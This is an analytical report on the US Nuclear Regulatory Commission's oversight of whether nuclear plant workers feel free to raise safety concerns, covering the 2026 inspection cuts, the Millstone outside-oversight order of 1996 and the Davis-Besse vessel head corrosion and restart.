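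King argued that the agency would still monitor the work environment through the residents' daily work or a deeper annual sample, and that regional offices could approve an IP 93100 inspection where they saw a problem. Residents know the plant and may notice that a normally talkative crew has gone quiet, but they are taking on work from the regional inspectors. Seven resident offices were less than 90% staffed in 2025, according to the NRC. Only inspectors with special training may run focus groups, so a resident without it would have to rely on individual interviews or ask for help.

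Most of the criticism within the agency was about the corrective action program. *Commissioner Crowell’s Comments on SECY-26-0014* objected that counting significant findings misrepresented the purpose of the team inspection, which was to check that a plant could catch problems before they became significant. *Commissioner Wright’s Comments on SECY-26-0014* said that leaving the job to resident inspectors would lose "a fresh perspective". The same argument applies to the work environment, since workers may find it easier to talk to a visitor than to an inspector their managers see every day. But Crowell accepted that residents might be able to take over the work environment part of the review, and Wright voted to limit the team to corrective action programs.

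Crowell also called the staff's account of inspection hours somewhat misleading, because hours had peaked at nearly 2,400 a year between 2007 and 2012 and had already fallen since then. He recalled a lesson of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, that the NRC had become too preoccupied with licensing new plants to pay enough attention to those already running. The agency is again moving resources from oversight to licensing.

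King acknowledged drawbacks, including a possible delay in spotting early signs of declining performance. The commissioners also approved a higher threshold for recording minor problems in public inspection reports. Some of these problems can point to a poor work environment, so inspectors will have fewer such clues.

The long-term fall in serious events supports spending less time on equipment that rarely fails, but it is a poor reason to ask fewer workers whether they are afraid to speak up, because Saint Lucie had a green rating while most of its operators distrusted senior management. The NRC probably would have found that problem despite the cuts, since the surge in allegations would still have alerted it. The cuts pose a greater risk at plants where frightened workers don't contact the NRC at all. Routine interviews were the agency's main way of finding those plants, even if 12 interviews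 were too few to do it reliably.

Better interviews would not have taken much inspector time. The NRC's *Safety Culture/Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Followup* (2021), a draft revision of IP 93100, allows one hour and two inspectors for a focus group. At that rate, inspectors could hear from 75 people in eight groups in 16 hours of combined time, plus preparation and writing. Even a full IP 93100 inspection at every site every three years, at the 2011 estimate of 60 to 80 hours, would average 20 to 27 hours a year per site, compared with the 773 hours a year that the cuts save at a typical site. Many of these inspections would find nothing wrong, but they would reach plants that the NRC can't identify from allegation counts.

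The NRC's staff plan to finish assessing the new program in December 2028, and the commissioners said the agency could adjust inspections again after "a significant decline in safety performance". Workers may stop reporting problems long before performance declines. Crowell wanted the staff to explain by the end of 2026 which indicators would show that the cuts had gone too far, but the commissioners' joint instructions did not include that deadline.

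## Millstone: an order for outside oversight

A company that receives a chilling effect letter is responsible for working out what is wrong in its own workplace. Northeast Utilities, which owned the Millstone plant in Waterford, Connecticut, had examined its own problems several times by 1996 but had changed little, so the NRC ordered it to hire an outside overseer. All three of the plant's reactors were shut down at the time, and none could restart without the NRC's permission.

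### What employees raised

In March 1992, George Galatis, an engineer at the company, was looking up specifications for a replacement part in the cooling system of Unit 1's spent fuel pool. Used fuel sits under water in the pool because it still gives off heat. According to TIME's *Nuclear Warriors*, Galatis needed to know how much heat the system had to remove, but the plant's safety report didn't include that calculation. He concluded that the plant was putting 23 million BTUs of heat into a pool analyzed for 8 million.

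The excess came from how Unit 1 refueled. Under federal guidelines, older plants of its kind were supposed to move only a third of their fuel into the pool in normal conditions, but Unit 1 had routinely moved all of it since the early 1970s, TIME reports. It also did not wait the required 250 hours for the fuel to cool.

Eric DeBarba, the company's vice president for nuclear engineering, told TIME that Galatis's calculations were too conservative. He said the pool had never boiled and there would be plenty of time to correct any problem. He also cited a 1977 NRC statement that allowed a plant to move the full core if this was "necessary or desirable for operational considerations". By October 1993 Galatis was writing to the head of the company's nuclear group.

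DeBarba may have been right that the pool was unlikely to boil, but the refueling practice also had to match the plant's license, and Galatis had found a real problem with that. In late 1995, NRC investigators identified potential violations in Unit 1's refueling, which did not match the safety analysis on file. The NRC then surveyed other plants and found that nine sites, with 15 reactors, had to change their licensing documents or practices, although it considered their safety margins adequate. The agency had known how Unit 1 moved its fuel, and TIME quotes its spokeswoman as saying, "We could have stopped them earlier."

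Another dispute at Unit 1 lasted three years. A supervisor concluded that a valve would leak after 22 years without maintenance, which cast doubt on the containment, the barrier that keeps radiation from escaping in an accident. The NRC's *FOIA/PA 99-158* (1999), a partly redacted case study, describes how the supervisor gave managers a choice between shutting the reactor down until someone had assessed the valve and relying on the precise wording of the license to keep running until the next refueling. At colleagues' request, the supervisor listed the option to keep running first. The engineering director still rejected the analysis, citing license information from a law firm. An engineering company eventually tested the valve and found its reliability unacceptable, and the unit's staff voted 17 to 1 that the containment was inoperable.

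By then the supervisor and a colleague had both been demoted in a November 1993 reorganization. The colleague had warned in writing that a program to check motor-operated valves was short of money and staff, and had lost responsibility for the program within days. Both employees had strong appraisals, but the managers who chose people for the new posts did not have appraisals in front of them.

An NRC team later re-examined these demotions and two other cases in *Report of Review, Millstone Units 1, 2, and 3* (1999). It concluded that the two supervisors' safety concerns had contributed to their demotions. It also found retaliation against an electrical engineering supervisor whom the company fired in August 1995. He had reported his boss for threatening to fire him if work on a safety system prolonged a refueling shutdown. The company's main example of his poor performance was an incident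 that happened while he was on vacation.

The team did not find enough evidence to conclude that the company had retaliated against three employees it laid off in January 1996. Coworkers confirmed weaknesses in their performance. But the evaluations of the people who kept their jobs no longer existed, so the team could not check whether the company had judged everyone by the same standard.

### What the NRC's review group found

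In December 1995 the NRC appointed a group to review how the company and the agency had handled ten years of employee concerns at Millstone. The group reported in September 1996 that dissent had not been tolerated at the plant for at least several years, and that this had led to repeated retaliation. It identified seven root causes, including managers' reluctance to admit mistakes, a lack of accountability and an ineffective employee concerns program.

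In a summary that the NRC (1996) released with the order, the group wrote, "None of the findings of this team are new." A company task group had reported a lack of trust between employees and managers in August 1991. An outside firm found in May 1995 that the old culture persisted. In January 1996, another internal study found that managers tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns, and that executives had never properly supported the concerns program. Millstone therefore had a concerns program, and accurate reports on its failings, throughout the years when it was punishing employees for raising concerns.

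Workers had sent the NRC an average of 42 allegations a year. The vast majority had little safety significance, according to the group, but many involved potentially important problems with procedures or quality assurance, and a few mattered for safety. This mix may help explain the managers' attitude, since a manager who assumed each new complaint was minor would usually have been right but would have missed the few serious ones.

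The group also criticized the NRC. It found that some of the agency's staff regarded allegations as a distraction from more important work. They had underreacted to claims of retaliation and had no effective way to assess whether a plant's workers felt free to speak. The group thought these problems might exist across the agency. In response, the NRC (1997) looked more closely at allegations from four other sites, including Saint Lucie and Watts Bar, where it confirmed chilled work environments decades later.

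Connecticut had meanwhile set up its own watchdog, the Nuclear Energy Advisory Council, whose members included appointees of the legislature and the towns around the plants. In 1996 the council blamed Millstone's problems largely on cost cutting by senior management.

### The order of October 24, 1996

Unit 1 shut down for refueling in November 1995, and Units 2 and 3 shut down in February and March 1996 after the company declared safety equipment inoperable. The company's treatment of its workers did not cause these shutdowns. In June the NRC put all three reactors in a category that required the commissioners' permission to restart, and in August it ordered an independent check of the plant's design. The October order added conditions about employees' concerns.

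The main clauses of the NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) were as follows.

| Subject | What the order required |
|---|---|
| Company plan | Within 60 days, submit and begin a comprehensive plan for resolving employees' safety concerns and preventing retaliation. The plan must address the root causes already identified. |
| Outside overseer | Within 30 days, propose an organization whose members had no direct previous involvement in the Millstone activities they would oversee. |
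| NRC approval | The NRC must approve the overseer, and then its oversight plan before the work begins. |
| Reporting | The overseer reports to the company and the NRC at the same time, at least every quarter. The company responds to each recommendation. |
| Concerns brought to the overseer | The overseer encourages the worker to go to the company, or failing that to the NRC. If the worker refuses both, the overseer passes the concern to the NRC. |
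| End | Oversight continues until the company shows by its performance that it has corrected the conditions that led to the order. |

The NRC approved the overseer's plan but only reviewed the company's, so the company remained responsible for its own methods. The overseer had free access to the site, and its duties included auditing technical reviews, investigating retaliation where necessary and surveying the workforce.

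The outside overseer reported to the company and the regulator at the same time, so the company could not edit bad news before the regulator saw it. Watts Bar had no such safeguard two decades later.

A worker who distrusted both the company and the NRC could talk to the overseer, but the overseer could not withhold the worker's name from the NRC. It did have to protect workers' identities from people with no need to know them.

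The order required the plan and the overseer to be in place before restart. It described a safety-conscious work environment as a goal but set no minimum standard that the environment had to meet before restart. In practice, the NRC could also demand evidence of improvement, because the commissioners had separate power over restart. The NRC thus gave its 1996 policy statement legal force at one plant, months before it considered a rule for the whole industry.

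### How Little Harbor measured progress

The company proposed Little Harbor Consultants, whose team included a former coordinator of another plant's concerns program and a lawyer who specialized in wrongful dismissal. NRC staff interviewed each member by telephone and required sworn statements that the firm and its team were financially independent of the company. The contract also barred the firm from working at any Northeast Utilities site for a year after the order ended, so that it would have no incentive to report favorably in the hope of future work.

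Because these checks took time, the NRC gave conditional approval only in April 1997 and approved the oversight plan in July, almost nine months after the order.

By then the company had started rebuilding its concerns program. Callan (1998), in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*, reported that the program had grown from three or four full-time staff to about 25. A panel of employees monitored the program and surveyed about 300 people every quarter. Little Harbor reviewed this work and judged it poor in July 1997. Program staff were not following their own manual or resolving concerns consistently, and some employees had lost confidence in them. By December, Little Harbor judged that the program was working effectively.

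For the restart decision, Little Harbor graded the company against four criteria that the company itself had written:

- Employees are willing to raise concerns.
- Managers evaluate, rank and resolve them effectively.
- The concerns program deals effectively with issues that other channels have not resolved.
- Line managers find and fix parts of the organization where the work environment is poor.

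Little Harbor assigned 12 attributes of a strong safety culture to these criteria and graded each one from red (a significant weakness) to green (world class), with yellow minus, yellow and yellow plus in between. A red or yellow minus was not good enough for restart. The grades were judgments based on interviews, case files and the company's handling of incidents, so two competent assessors might have disagreed about a yellow minus. But Little Harbor had to defend its grades in front of the company, the regulator and the public.

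Little Harbor's most systematic evidence came from two rounds of structured interviews, with 239 people in June and July 1997 and 298 in February 1998. It interviewed people from every department and work group, so it was less likely to miss a single department where people were afraid to raise concerns, as the NRC's routine check had at Saint Lucie. The questions covered people's willingness to raise concerns and their confidence that the company would handle them properly. Little Harbor also reported that 88% of the people it contacted who had used the concerns program would use it again. That is a good result, but it leaves out anyone who had been too afraid to use the program.

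The numbers of concerns and allegations also changed, although Callan's figures need some interpretation.

| Period | Concerns to the company's program | Allegations to the NRC | Concerns per allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 96 | 71 | 1.4 |
| 1997 | 199 | 74 | 2.7 |
| January–February 1998 | 47 | 10 | 4.7 |

Millstone had 74 allegations in 1997, the most of any US nuclear site. Although the recovery was failing by that measure alone, employees were taking many more problems to the company. The company confirmed about 55% of them in each of the two full years, so the complaints did not get weaker as their number rose. Part of the increase may still reflect a decision to invite concerns of every kind, including ones about pay and schedules.

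In December 1997 and January 1998, an NRC team evaluated both the concerns program and Little Harbor, the outside overseer. It found that Little Harbor had not yet examined the employee panel and was not formally tracking the company's responses to its recommendations. Little Harbor's first quarterly report mostly referred readers to meeting slides. Little Harbor corrected these faults, but they show that the NRC had to keep checking the consultant's work after approving it.

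Little Harbor made about 111 recommendations in seven public meetings. By April 1998 it had fully accepted the company's response to 43 of them and accepted another 24 subject to monitoring. It was still evaluating 40, and the company had not yet answered the other four, so "acceptable for restart" did not mean that every recommendation had been resolved.

### Retaliation cases during the recovery

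In July 1997 the company disciplined current and former members of the training department, who alleged retaliation. That summer it also acted against two contractors who worked on motor-operated valves. One of the demoted supervisors had raised concerns about such valves five years earlier. The company later decided that it had treated the contractors inappropriately and reversed its action.

Little Harbor investigated both incidents and published its findings. The company then created an Executive Review Board to review every proposed written reprimand, suspension, demotion or dismissal of an employee or contractor. The board checked whether the action was retaliatory and how it would affect coworkers.

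In a third incident, while the NRC's evaluation team was on site, the company removed a maintenance manager and the manager's staff questioned the decision. NRC staff thought the company responded faster this time, and they saw the three cases as evidence that managers had become willing to admit mistakes. This is a generous reading, since two of the cases came well after the company had adopted its plan and begun training its managers. But the reversal of the contractors' punishment was a real change at a plant where a supervisor had been fired over something that happened while he was on vacation.

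The public could follow much of this at nine open meetings that the company, the NRC and Little Harbor held near the plant between May 1997 and April 1998. Little Harbor presented its criticisms at these meetings.

### Restart and the end of the order

In April 1998, NRC staff recommended that the work environment no longer block Unit 3's restart. Little Harbor had found the company acceptable on all four criteria, and the staff reached the same conclusion from its own file reviews and interviews. Little Harbor also noted that the company was spending an "extraordinary level of resources" on the work environment, so it was unclear what would happen when the spending fell.

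The commissioners accepted the recommendation on the condition that Little Harbor stay. They authorized the restart on June 15, after reviewing the remaining technical issues, and the reactor started in July. The company permanently closed Unit 1 that month without restarting it.

The state's Nuclear Energy Advisory Council had been less confident in an earlier report. It said that the most difficult restart condition to judge was whether the culture had changed enough, and that some employees still did not feel comfortable reporting concerns to management.

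The next dispute was over when Little Harbor should leave. Travers, who had succeeded Callan as the NRC's executive director for operations, recommended ending the order because the company had sustained its performance for seven months with little help from Little Harbor (*Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, 1999). Travers still saw "some fragility" in the programs. The company was about to reorganize its management, and an enforcement case over the valve contractors remained open.

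At the commissioners' meeting on January 19, Little Harbor supported lifting the order, and representatives of an employee group were generally positive. The state council wanted the NRC to relax the order and keep Little Harbor on call. According to the transcript of the NRC's *Meeting on Status of Third Party Oversight* (1999), the agency's inspector general had just reported on how NRC staff had handled harassment complaints at Millstone, and some critics were accusing the agency of a whitewash.

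Four of the five commissioners voted to lift the order. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999) gives their reasons. Greta Dicus thought the company should have the chance to demonstrate its own commitment. Jeffrey Merrifield relied partly on the company's promise to continue outside audits. The chairman, Shirley Jackson, objected that the staff's case also depended on these audits, which would not be legally required once the order ended. She wanted a modified order or the plant's license to require them until the commissioners had decided on Unit 2 and the reorganization was over.

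Jackson had the better argument, because the company's earlier voluntary efforts had failed and a narrower order would have burdened it little. The company kept its promise. With the NRC staff's agreement, it changed the contract clause that barred it from rehiring Little Harbor, and the firm returned for periodic reviews. The change was convenient for everyone, but it removed the safeguard against an overseer flattering a future client. An overseer at another plant might now expect the same exception.

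The NRC lifted the order on March 11, 1999. It approved Unit 2's restart on April 28, after the company satisfied the separate order on the plant's design, and the reactor began raising power on May 14, according to the Nuclear Energy Advisory Council (2000).

Little Harbor reported in July that the work environment was about the same as when the order ended, with some parts better and others worse. It saw improvement in the fall. In the Nuclear Energy Advisory Council's *Verbatim Proceedings* (2000), Billie Garde of Little Harbor gave figures on why employees used the concerns program instead of going to their managers. The share citing fear of retaliation fell from 5.7% in 1998 to about 2% in 1999 and zero in the most recent quarter. She also described problems in the maintenance department and among new supervisors, some of whom had not been trained or had not absorbed the training.

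An incident at Unit 3 is at least as informative as these percentages. In May 1999, an inspector in the company's oversight group stopped work during a refueling because of poor planning and failures to follow procedures. Managers corrected the problems within a week, and the shutdown lasted two weeks longer as a result. A few years earlier, a Millstone supervisor had reported a threat of dismissal for this kind of delay.

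### What caused the recovery

Penalties explain little of Millstone's recovery. The NRC had cited the plant repeatedly before 1996 without changing how managers treated people. It later imposed a then-record fine of $2.1 million for safety problems that had built up over the years, but the recovery was already under way. The shutdown was far more expensive. Repair costs and lost revenue nearly bankrupted the company, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017). In April 1999, a month after lifting the order, the NRC issued a notice of violation over the two older retaliation cases, although its review team had advised against enforcement. The notice gave the employees some official recognition but came too late to influence the recovery.

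The shutdown is the most plausible reason that the company acted in 1997 on findings it had ignored since 1991. Every month of delay cost it money, and it could not restart the reactors until it satisfied the NRC about its handling of employee concerns. Few regulators have such leverage, and the NRC had it partly by luck, because design and equipment problems had already stopped the reactors.

New managers also deserve much of the credit. Bruce Kenyon, who was running the company's nuclear business by the time of the order, brought in experienced leaders on loan from other companies. Employees' average rating of their managers, on a scale from 1 to 8, rose from 4.71 in November 1996 to 5.70 in June 1997 and 5.80 in November 1997. Most of the improvement came before Little Harbor had finished its first interviews. These ratings are only indirect evidence, because people can rate a manager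 highly and still hesitate to report a problem. According to an NRC presentation, Lee Olivier, Millstone's chief nuclear officer, credited the restoration of trust with employees at a meeting in April 1999.

But new managers and a costly shutdown did not prevent the retaliation cases of 1997, or the faults that Little Harbor found in the concerns program that July. The review board, the improvements to the program and the reversal of the contractors' punishment all followed those events. Outside oversight probably made the company notice and correct mistakes that its new leaders would otherwise have missed or defended. Paul Blanch, who had left Millstone after filing retaliation complaints, told the NRC that he had come back as a consultant to the concerns program.

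Because Millstone was a single plant that made several changes at once, nobody can measure how much each one contributed. The case for a concerns program on its own is weak, because Millstone already had one when its managers were punishing people for raising concerns. The evidence is better for a well-staffed program that an outsider inspects, at a company that can't resume business until the regulator is satisfied.

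### The later record

The energy company Dominion later bought Millstone. According to The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021), all of the NRC's inspection findings there in 2020 were green, the lowest level of significance, and the plant was under normal oversight. A Dominion executive said it still had an employee concerns program.

The NRC's annual counts for Millstone show few allegations from people who work there.

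| Year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onsite allegations | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

These numbers are far below the 74 allegations counted in 1997, even allowing for the differences. The 1997 figure covers allegations from any source, at a three-reactor site in the middle of a huge repair effort. The recent counts are also well below the NRC's threshold for a closer review. Nothing in these counts suggests that the conditions of the 1990s have returned.

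The drop from four allegations to one could be due to chance. If allegations arrived at random at a steady average of 2.6 a year, about four years in five would have a count between one and four. A low count also doesn't prove that workers feel free to speak. In 2024 the NRC confirmed a chilled work environment at Saint Lucie, which had four onsite allegations in 2023, the same number as Millstone in its highest year of the five.

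## Davis-Besse: measuring the work environment before restart

Managers at Millstone punished people for reporting problems. Signs of a leak were visible for years at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Oak Harbor, Ohio, but managers did not find the source. In early March 2002, during a shutdown for refueling and inspection, workers discovered that the leak had eaten most of the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. The plant's operator, the FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), spent the next two years repairing the reactor and trying to convince the NRC that the plant's work environment had improved.

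### The hole in the vessel head

The reactor vessel holds the fuel and the water that cools it. Its lid, called the vessel head, is made of steel about six inches thick and weighs 80 tons. Some of the vertical tubes that pass through the head had cracked. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction, and acid leaking through the cracks corroded the steel, probably over several years. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) describes a cavity in the head the size of a pineapple. At the bottom of the cavity, only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained. The lining was not designed to hold pressure, and it had begun to bulge.

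If the lining had burst, cooling water would have escaped from the vessel. The fuel would then probably have melted unless the backup safety systems worked. The NRC rated the problem "red", its most serious category, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

The plant had shown plenty of warning signs. Boric acid had collected on the vessel head and clogged air monitors. During the 2000 refueling, an NRC resident inspector saw evidence of rust and boric acid on the head. But the inspectors did not realize what these signs could mean and did not fully report them to colleagues who might have understood them. The NRC also considered FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

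FENOC's program for controlling boric acid should have caught the leak. The company later traced its missed opportunities back to the late 1980s and taught the history to every employee. Richard Wilkins, a company spokesman, told EHS Today, a trade magazine, that the training was "painful to sit through".

### The shutdown order the NRC did not issue

The NRC nearly shut down the reactor before anyone found the hole. After cracked tubes turned up at another plant, the agency asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by December 31, 2001, which required a shutdown, or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its planned refueling at the end of March. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order, but the agency instead agreed to a compromise date in mid-February.

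GAO concluded that the NRC's process for this decision lacked credibility. The agency had no guidance on when to shut a plant down, so its staff used guidance meant for changing a plant's license. They initially found that the plant did not meet several of its safety factors. The NRC then accepted the delay without recording whether, or how, the plant had come to meet them, and gave no rationale for more than a year. GAO's consultants said the agency's risk estimate was too low, but even that estimate exceeded the level the agency generally accepted.

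The staff did not know about the cavity when they made the decision, so it would be unfair to judge them as if they had. But their own risk estimate at the time should have made the delay harder to accept.

### Problems that people reported and managers tolerated

*The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (Lochbaum, 2017) quotes a June 2003 letter to Ohio congressman Dennis Kucinich in which the NRC compared Davis-Besse with Millstone. According to the letter, Millstone's employees had held back from raising issues because they feared retaliation. Davis-Besse's employees did raise issues, but saw managers handle them inadequately or leave them "uncorrected for long periods of time".

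This helps explain why the plant's channels for concerns did not prevent the corrosion. The plant had an ombudsman for concerns that employees did not want to raise with a supervisor. An ombudsman is most useful when managers don't know about a problem because employees are afraid to tell them, and less useful when managers already have the reports and have decided that the problem can wait. An employee could still have told the NRC that the plant was mishandling the leak, but resident inspectors had seen some of the same evidence and had not been alarmed.

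Like fear, inaction can stop people from reporting problems, and Wilkins said it had done so at Davis-Besse. Some employees may also have been pressured to keep quiet. Howard Whitcomb, a former NRC inspector who managed preventive maintenance at the plant in the 1980s, told EHS Today that managers had ordered him in 1988 to change a critical 75-page report, and that he left rather than change it.

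Wilkins had a stake in describing the problem as inaction rather than intimidation. But outside consultants reached a similar conclusion in 2003, when most employees told them that the difficulty had been getting issues resolved. FENOC adopted a definition of a safety-conscious work environment that reflected this. As presented that October, it included employees' confidence that problems "will be effectively evaluated and corrected" (FENOC, 2003). The NRC's 1996 policy statement also calls for licensees to resolve concerns as well as encourage employees to raise them.

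### Andrew Siemaszko

Fear became a bigger issue after FENOC dismissed Andrew Siemaszko in 2002. Siemaszko, the engineer responsible for the reactor's cooling system, said the company had fired him for raising safety concerns. FENOC wrote to the NRC with its own reasons, and the press covered the dispute.

In 2008, a federal jury convicted Siemaszko of misleading the NRC about the condition of the vessel head. He received probation and a fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2010. The company had already admitted in 2006 that its employees knowingly misled the agency while the company was seeking to delay the shutdown, and had agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. The jury did not have to decide why FENOC fired Siemaszko, so the conviction does not rule out retaliation. But it is misleading to present him simply as an engineer who lost his job for telling the truth.

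In 2003, long before the trial, NRC inspectors asked 39 of his coworkers whether FENOC's letter had made them, or might have made others, less willing to raise concerns, especially with the NRC. Fewer than a third answered, and three-quarters of those said it had not made them less willing. When the inspectors asked for details, 46% of those who replied said "maybe" and 31% said that others might be less willing, which is consistent with six and four people out of 13. That is too few to measure the effect on the whole plant, but it shows that some workers had noticed the case and thought it might discourage people from raising concerns.

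### What FENOC changed

In March 2003, FENOC replaced the ombudsman with an employee concerns program. The NRC (2004) reviewed the program in a special inspection that ended that December and considered it a significant improvement. Program staff received more concerns than before and handled them effectively, and by the end of the year their investigations matched the best in the industry.

The NRC attributed much of this improvement to experienced contractors, but FENOC had since let all of them go. It had also given the program's manager, who had limited experience, responsibility for programs at two other plants. Program staff were also advising line managers on proposed personnel actions, which made the staff look less independent to the employees they were supposed to help.

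The staff also missed patterns. More than ten people separately complained that someone was discouraging workers from writing condition reports, the entries in the plant's corrective action program. The staff investigated each complaint on its own and substantiated none. They treated several complaints about a chilled environment at a contractor the same way. It may be impossible to prove what a supervisor said to a worker, but ten similar complaints are a good reason to look at the whole group.

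A new committee of managers, the Safety Conscious Work Environment Review Team, reviewed proposed punishments, as Millstone's Executive Review Board had done. The team at first interpreted its job narrowly and did not routinely review reassignments or decisions to withdraw a worker's qualifications. It did not review contractors' actions against their own employees at all.

FENOC trained its managers in the law on retaliation and in how to avoid discouraging people from speaking up. The NRC thought the material was good but found that some managers still did not fully understand or accept it. The company also held regular meetings at which about a dozen employees could raise concerns with a senior executive. In the NRC's interviews, 80% of those who answered said they felt free to participate openly in these meetings.

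### How FENOC and the NRC measured the work environment

FENOC hired the consulting firm Performance, Safety, and Health Associates to evaluate the plant's safety culture in February 2003. The firm's report, *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003), draws on a written survey, 88 interviews, more than 50 observations of meetings and other work, rating scales and company documents. The consultants compared the results from different methods so they did not have to rely on survey answers alone.

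The survey went to all 830 permanent employees but not to contractors, and 661 people responded, which is a good response rate. The consultants had wanted to interview eight more people, six of them from operations. The NRC noted that FENOC, rather than the consultants, had chosen the interviewees. It saw no sign that this had distorted the findings, because the different methods produced similar results.

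The consultants found that employees generally felt free to raise safety concerns. But the plant did not clearly show any of the five characteristics the consultants were looking for, such as clear accountability for safety and a habit of learning from experience. Managers thought the plant paid more attention to safety than their staff did, a gap the consultants had not typically seen at other nuclear plants. People were reluctant to challenge senior managers, and discussion in meetings was livelier when those managers were absent. Many employees also thought senior managers had not accepted responsibility for the corrosion.

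FENOC and the NRC collected other evidence before the restart.

| Date | Who asked | Who answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2003 | Outside consultants | 661 of 830 permanent employees | High overall score for attention to safety, but a gap between managers and staff |
| March 2003 | The plant's quality assurance group | 88 supervisors and workers | Over 95% thought managers wanted problems reported; about 80% thought concerns had been effectively resolved |
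| May 2003 | NRC inspectors | 39 workers | 90% were satisfied with their protection against retaliation |
| November 2003 | The employee concerns program | Number not given by the NRC | More negative answers than in March in several departments |
| Early 2004 | NRC inspectors | 120 people | More negative about managers than in May 2003 |

(The percentages from May 2003 cover only the people who answered each question.)

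The March results fit the idea that inaction was a bigger problem than fear, since more people believed managers wanted to hear about problems than believed the problems got fixed.

The NRC's sample of 39 workers, from a plant with 21 organizations, was too small to detect trouble in one department, as in the routine check at Saint Lucie. Some of the answers are also hard to believe. According to the inspection report, 90% of those who answered had already submitted an issue to the employee concerns program, which was only about two months old in May. At the Tennessee Valley Authority, about 10% of nuclear employees had ever used their program. The Davis-Besse workers may have misunderstood the question, or the report may contain a mistake.

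FENOC's managers themselves also graded dozens of aspects of the plant's safety culture as red, yellow, white or green, and combined the grades into an overall rating. They planned to use a simple average, which can hide a serious problem. If red were worth one point and green four, a plant with nine greens and one red would average 3.7, which rounds up to green, even if the red meant that operators were afraid to report errors. After the NRC's inspectors objected, FENOC replaced the average with a judgment about each aspect.

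### Where the 70% figure comes from

*Chillin’ at the NRC* (Lochbaum, 2015) gives the often-repeated figure that only 70% of Davis-Besse's workforce felt free to raise concerns with management. It also reports that 67% believed that managers wanted concerns reported and listened willingly, and that 21% disagreed that management did not tolerate retaliation. It attributes these figures to an outside survey commissioned by the plant's owner but does not give the survey's name, date or sample size.

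Lochbaum's figures do not appear in the consultants' April 2003 report. The NRC's February 2004 inspection report gives a figure of 70%, but for the share of interviewees who thought the employee concerns program tracked concerns to completion and told employees the results. Most of those who gave further details then said they weren't sure. Lochbaum's figures may come from an earlier company survey, since the consultants had the results of one before they arrived in February 2003. Until someone identifies the survey, Lochbaum's 70% is weak evidence of how employees felt just before the restart.

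Lochbaum's 2017 report uses different figures, from a company presentation of October 1, 2003. Seven percent of workers said they could not raise concerns without fear of retaliation, 8% said they had suffered harassment or retaliation for raising them, and 15% knew of coworkers who had. The presentation predates the November survey, so these figures can't come from that survey either.

The 70% and the 7% could both be right. If 70% of respondents agree that they feel free to speak, 7% disagree and 23% are neutral, a critic can report that 30% did not feel free and the company can report that only 7% were afraid. The two numbers may also come from different years. Anyone comparing such surveys needs the exact question and the number of neutral answers.

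### The decline in November 2003

The employee concerns program surveyed the workforce in March 2003 and again in November. In the second survey, staff in operations, plant engineering and quality assurance answered some questions more negatively, as did maintenance staff to a lesser extent. Those questions covered freedom to raise concerns, whether production came before safety, whether condition reports led to results, and managers' involvement. Confidence that people could speak without fear of retaliation fell in some key departments. The NRC's report gives no percentages, so the size of the decline is unclear.

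The results by department are more informative than a plant-wide average would have been. Operators run the reactor, and quality assurance staff are supposed to find other people's mistakes, so fear in either group is especially dangerous. The NRC refused to close the management and human performance item on its restart checklist until it understood the decline.

A later inspection report, by the NRC (2004), lists five causes that FENOC's outside reviewers identified:

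- Managers communicated poorly.
- People had worked long hours for too long.
- Employees did not believe the daily work schedule.
- Some managers made remarks that contradicted their leadership training.
- Employees did not understand why the plant wanted condition reports about even minor problems.

When the consultants visited in February 2003, employees said they had been working as many as 70 or 72 hours a week for at least six months. By early 2004, more than 80% of the people the NRC interviewed said that a schedule of six or more 12-hour shifts a week had affected them, and some admitted making errors.

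Sandy Buchanan, director of the environmental group Ohio Citizen Action, told EHS Today that the NRC had asked why employees were unhappy instead of whether managers were breaking the law. She wanted the agency to investigate the reported misconduct and run its own confidential survey. Her objection has some merit, because exhaustion explains complaints about the schedule better than it explains a growing fear of retaliation. People the NRC interviewed also described incidents that they thought could be retaliation, but the existing survey could not establish that any manager had retaliated.

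### Restart under a confirmatory order

NRC staff recommended restart on February 26, 2004, and the agency approved it on March 8, according to the NRC's *News and Correspondence for 2004*. NRC inspectors found that FENOC had identified the causes of the November decline, had acted on some of them, and had suitable ways to check the results. They had also concluded that the company's earlier changes had improved the plant's safety culture overall, but the NRC had not concluded that the work environment was fully repaired.

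On the day it approved the restart, the NRC issued a confirmatory order requiring yearly outside assessments of safety culture, operations, engineering and the corrective action program. Lochbaum reports that the safety culture assessments had to continue for at least five years. The order probably made it easier for the NRC to approve the restart while these problems remained, because the agency could enforce the follow-up.

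The NRC's requirement also went further than FENOC's own plan. The company had intended to commission outside safety culture assessments in 2004 and 2006, but had not formally committed to who would do them or exactly when. The NRC required outside assessments at Davis-Besse from the start, whereas at Millstone its chairman had argued unsuccessfully for keeping outside audits legally binding after the overseer left. The annual assessments were less intensive than Millstone's continuous oversight, though, and could easily miss a few bad months.

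### What improved and what slipped after the restart

In July and August 2004, NRC inspectors held 11 focus groups and interviewed security staff individually. The NRC concluded that FENOC's response to the November survey had generally helped and that the work environment was good enough for the plant to keep running. The team that reviewed punishments was also doing its job better.

But managers had communicated badly about two events, and some people in operations and maintenance had become less willing to report their own errors or challenge senior managers. FENOC had no way to check whether employees had received and understood its messages. Its Teamwork, Ownership and Pride Team, set up to deal with new problems in the work environment, was not doing what its charter called for, and the inspectors doubted that it could help.

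The inspectors also found that FENOC had misunderstood one of its employees' complaints. Employees had worried that the corrective action program could not cope with so many condition reports, and that problems would take longer to fix. The company responded by explaining why it wanted people to report minor problems, but it had no specific plan to deal with the extra workload. This was worrying because unresolved reports had been the original problem at the plant.

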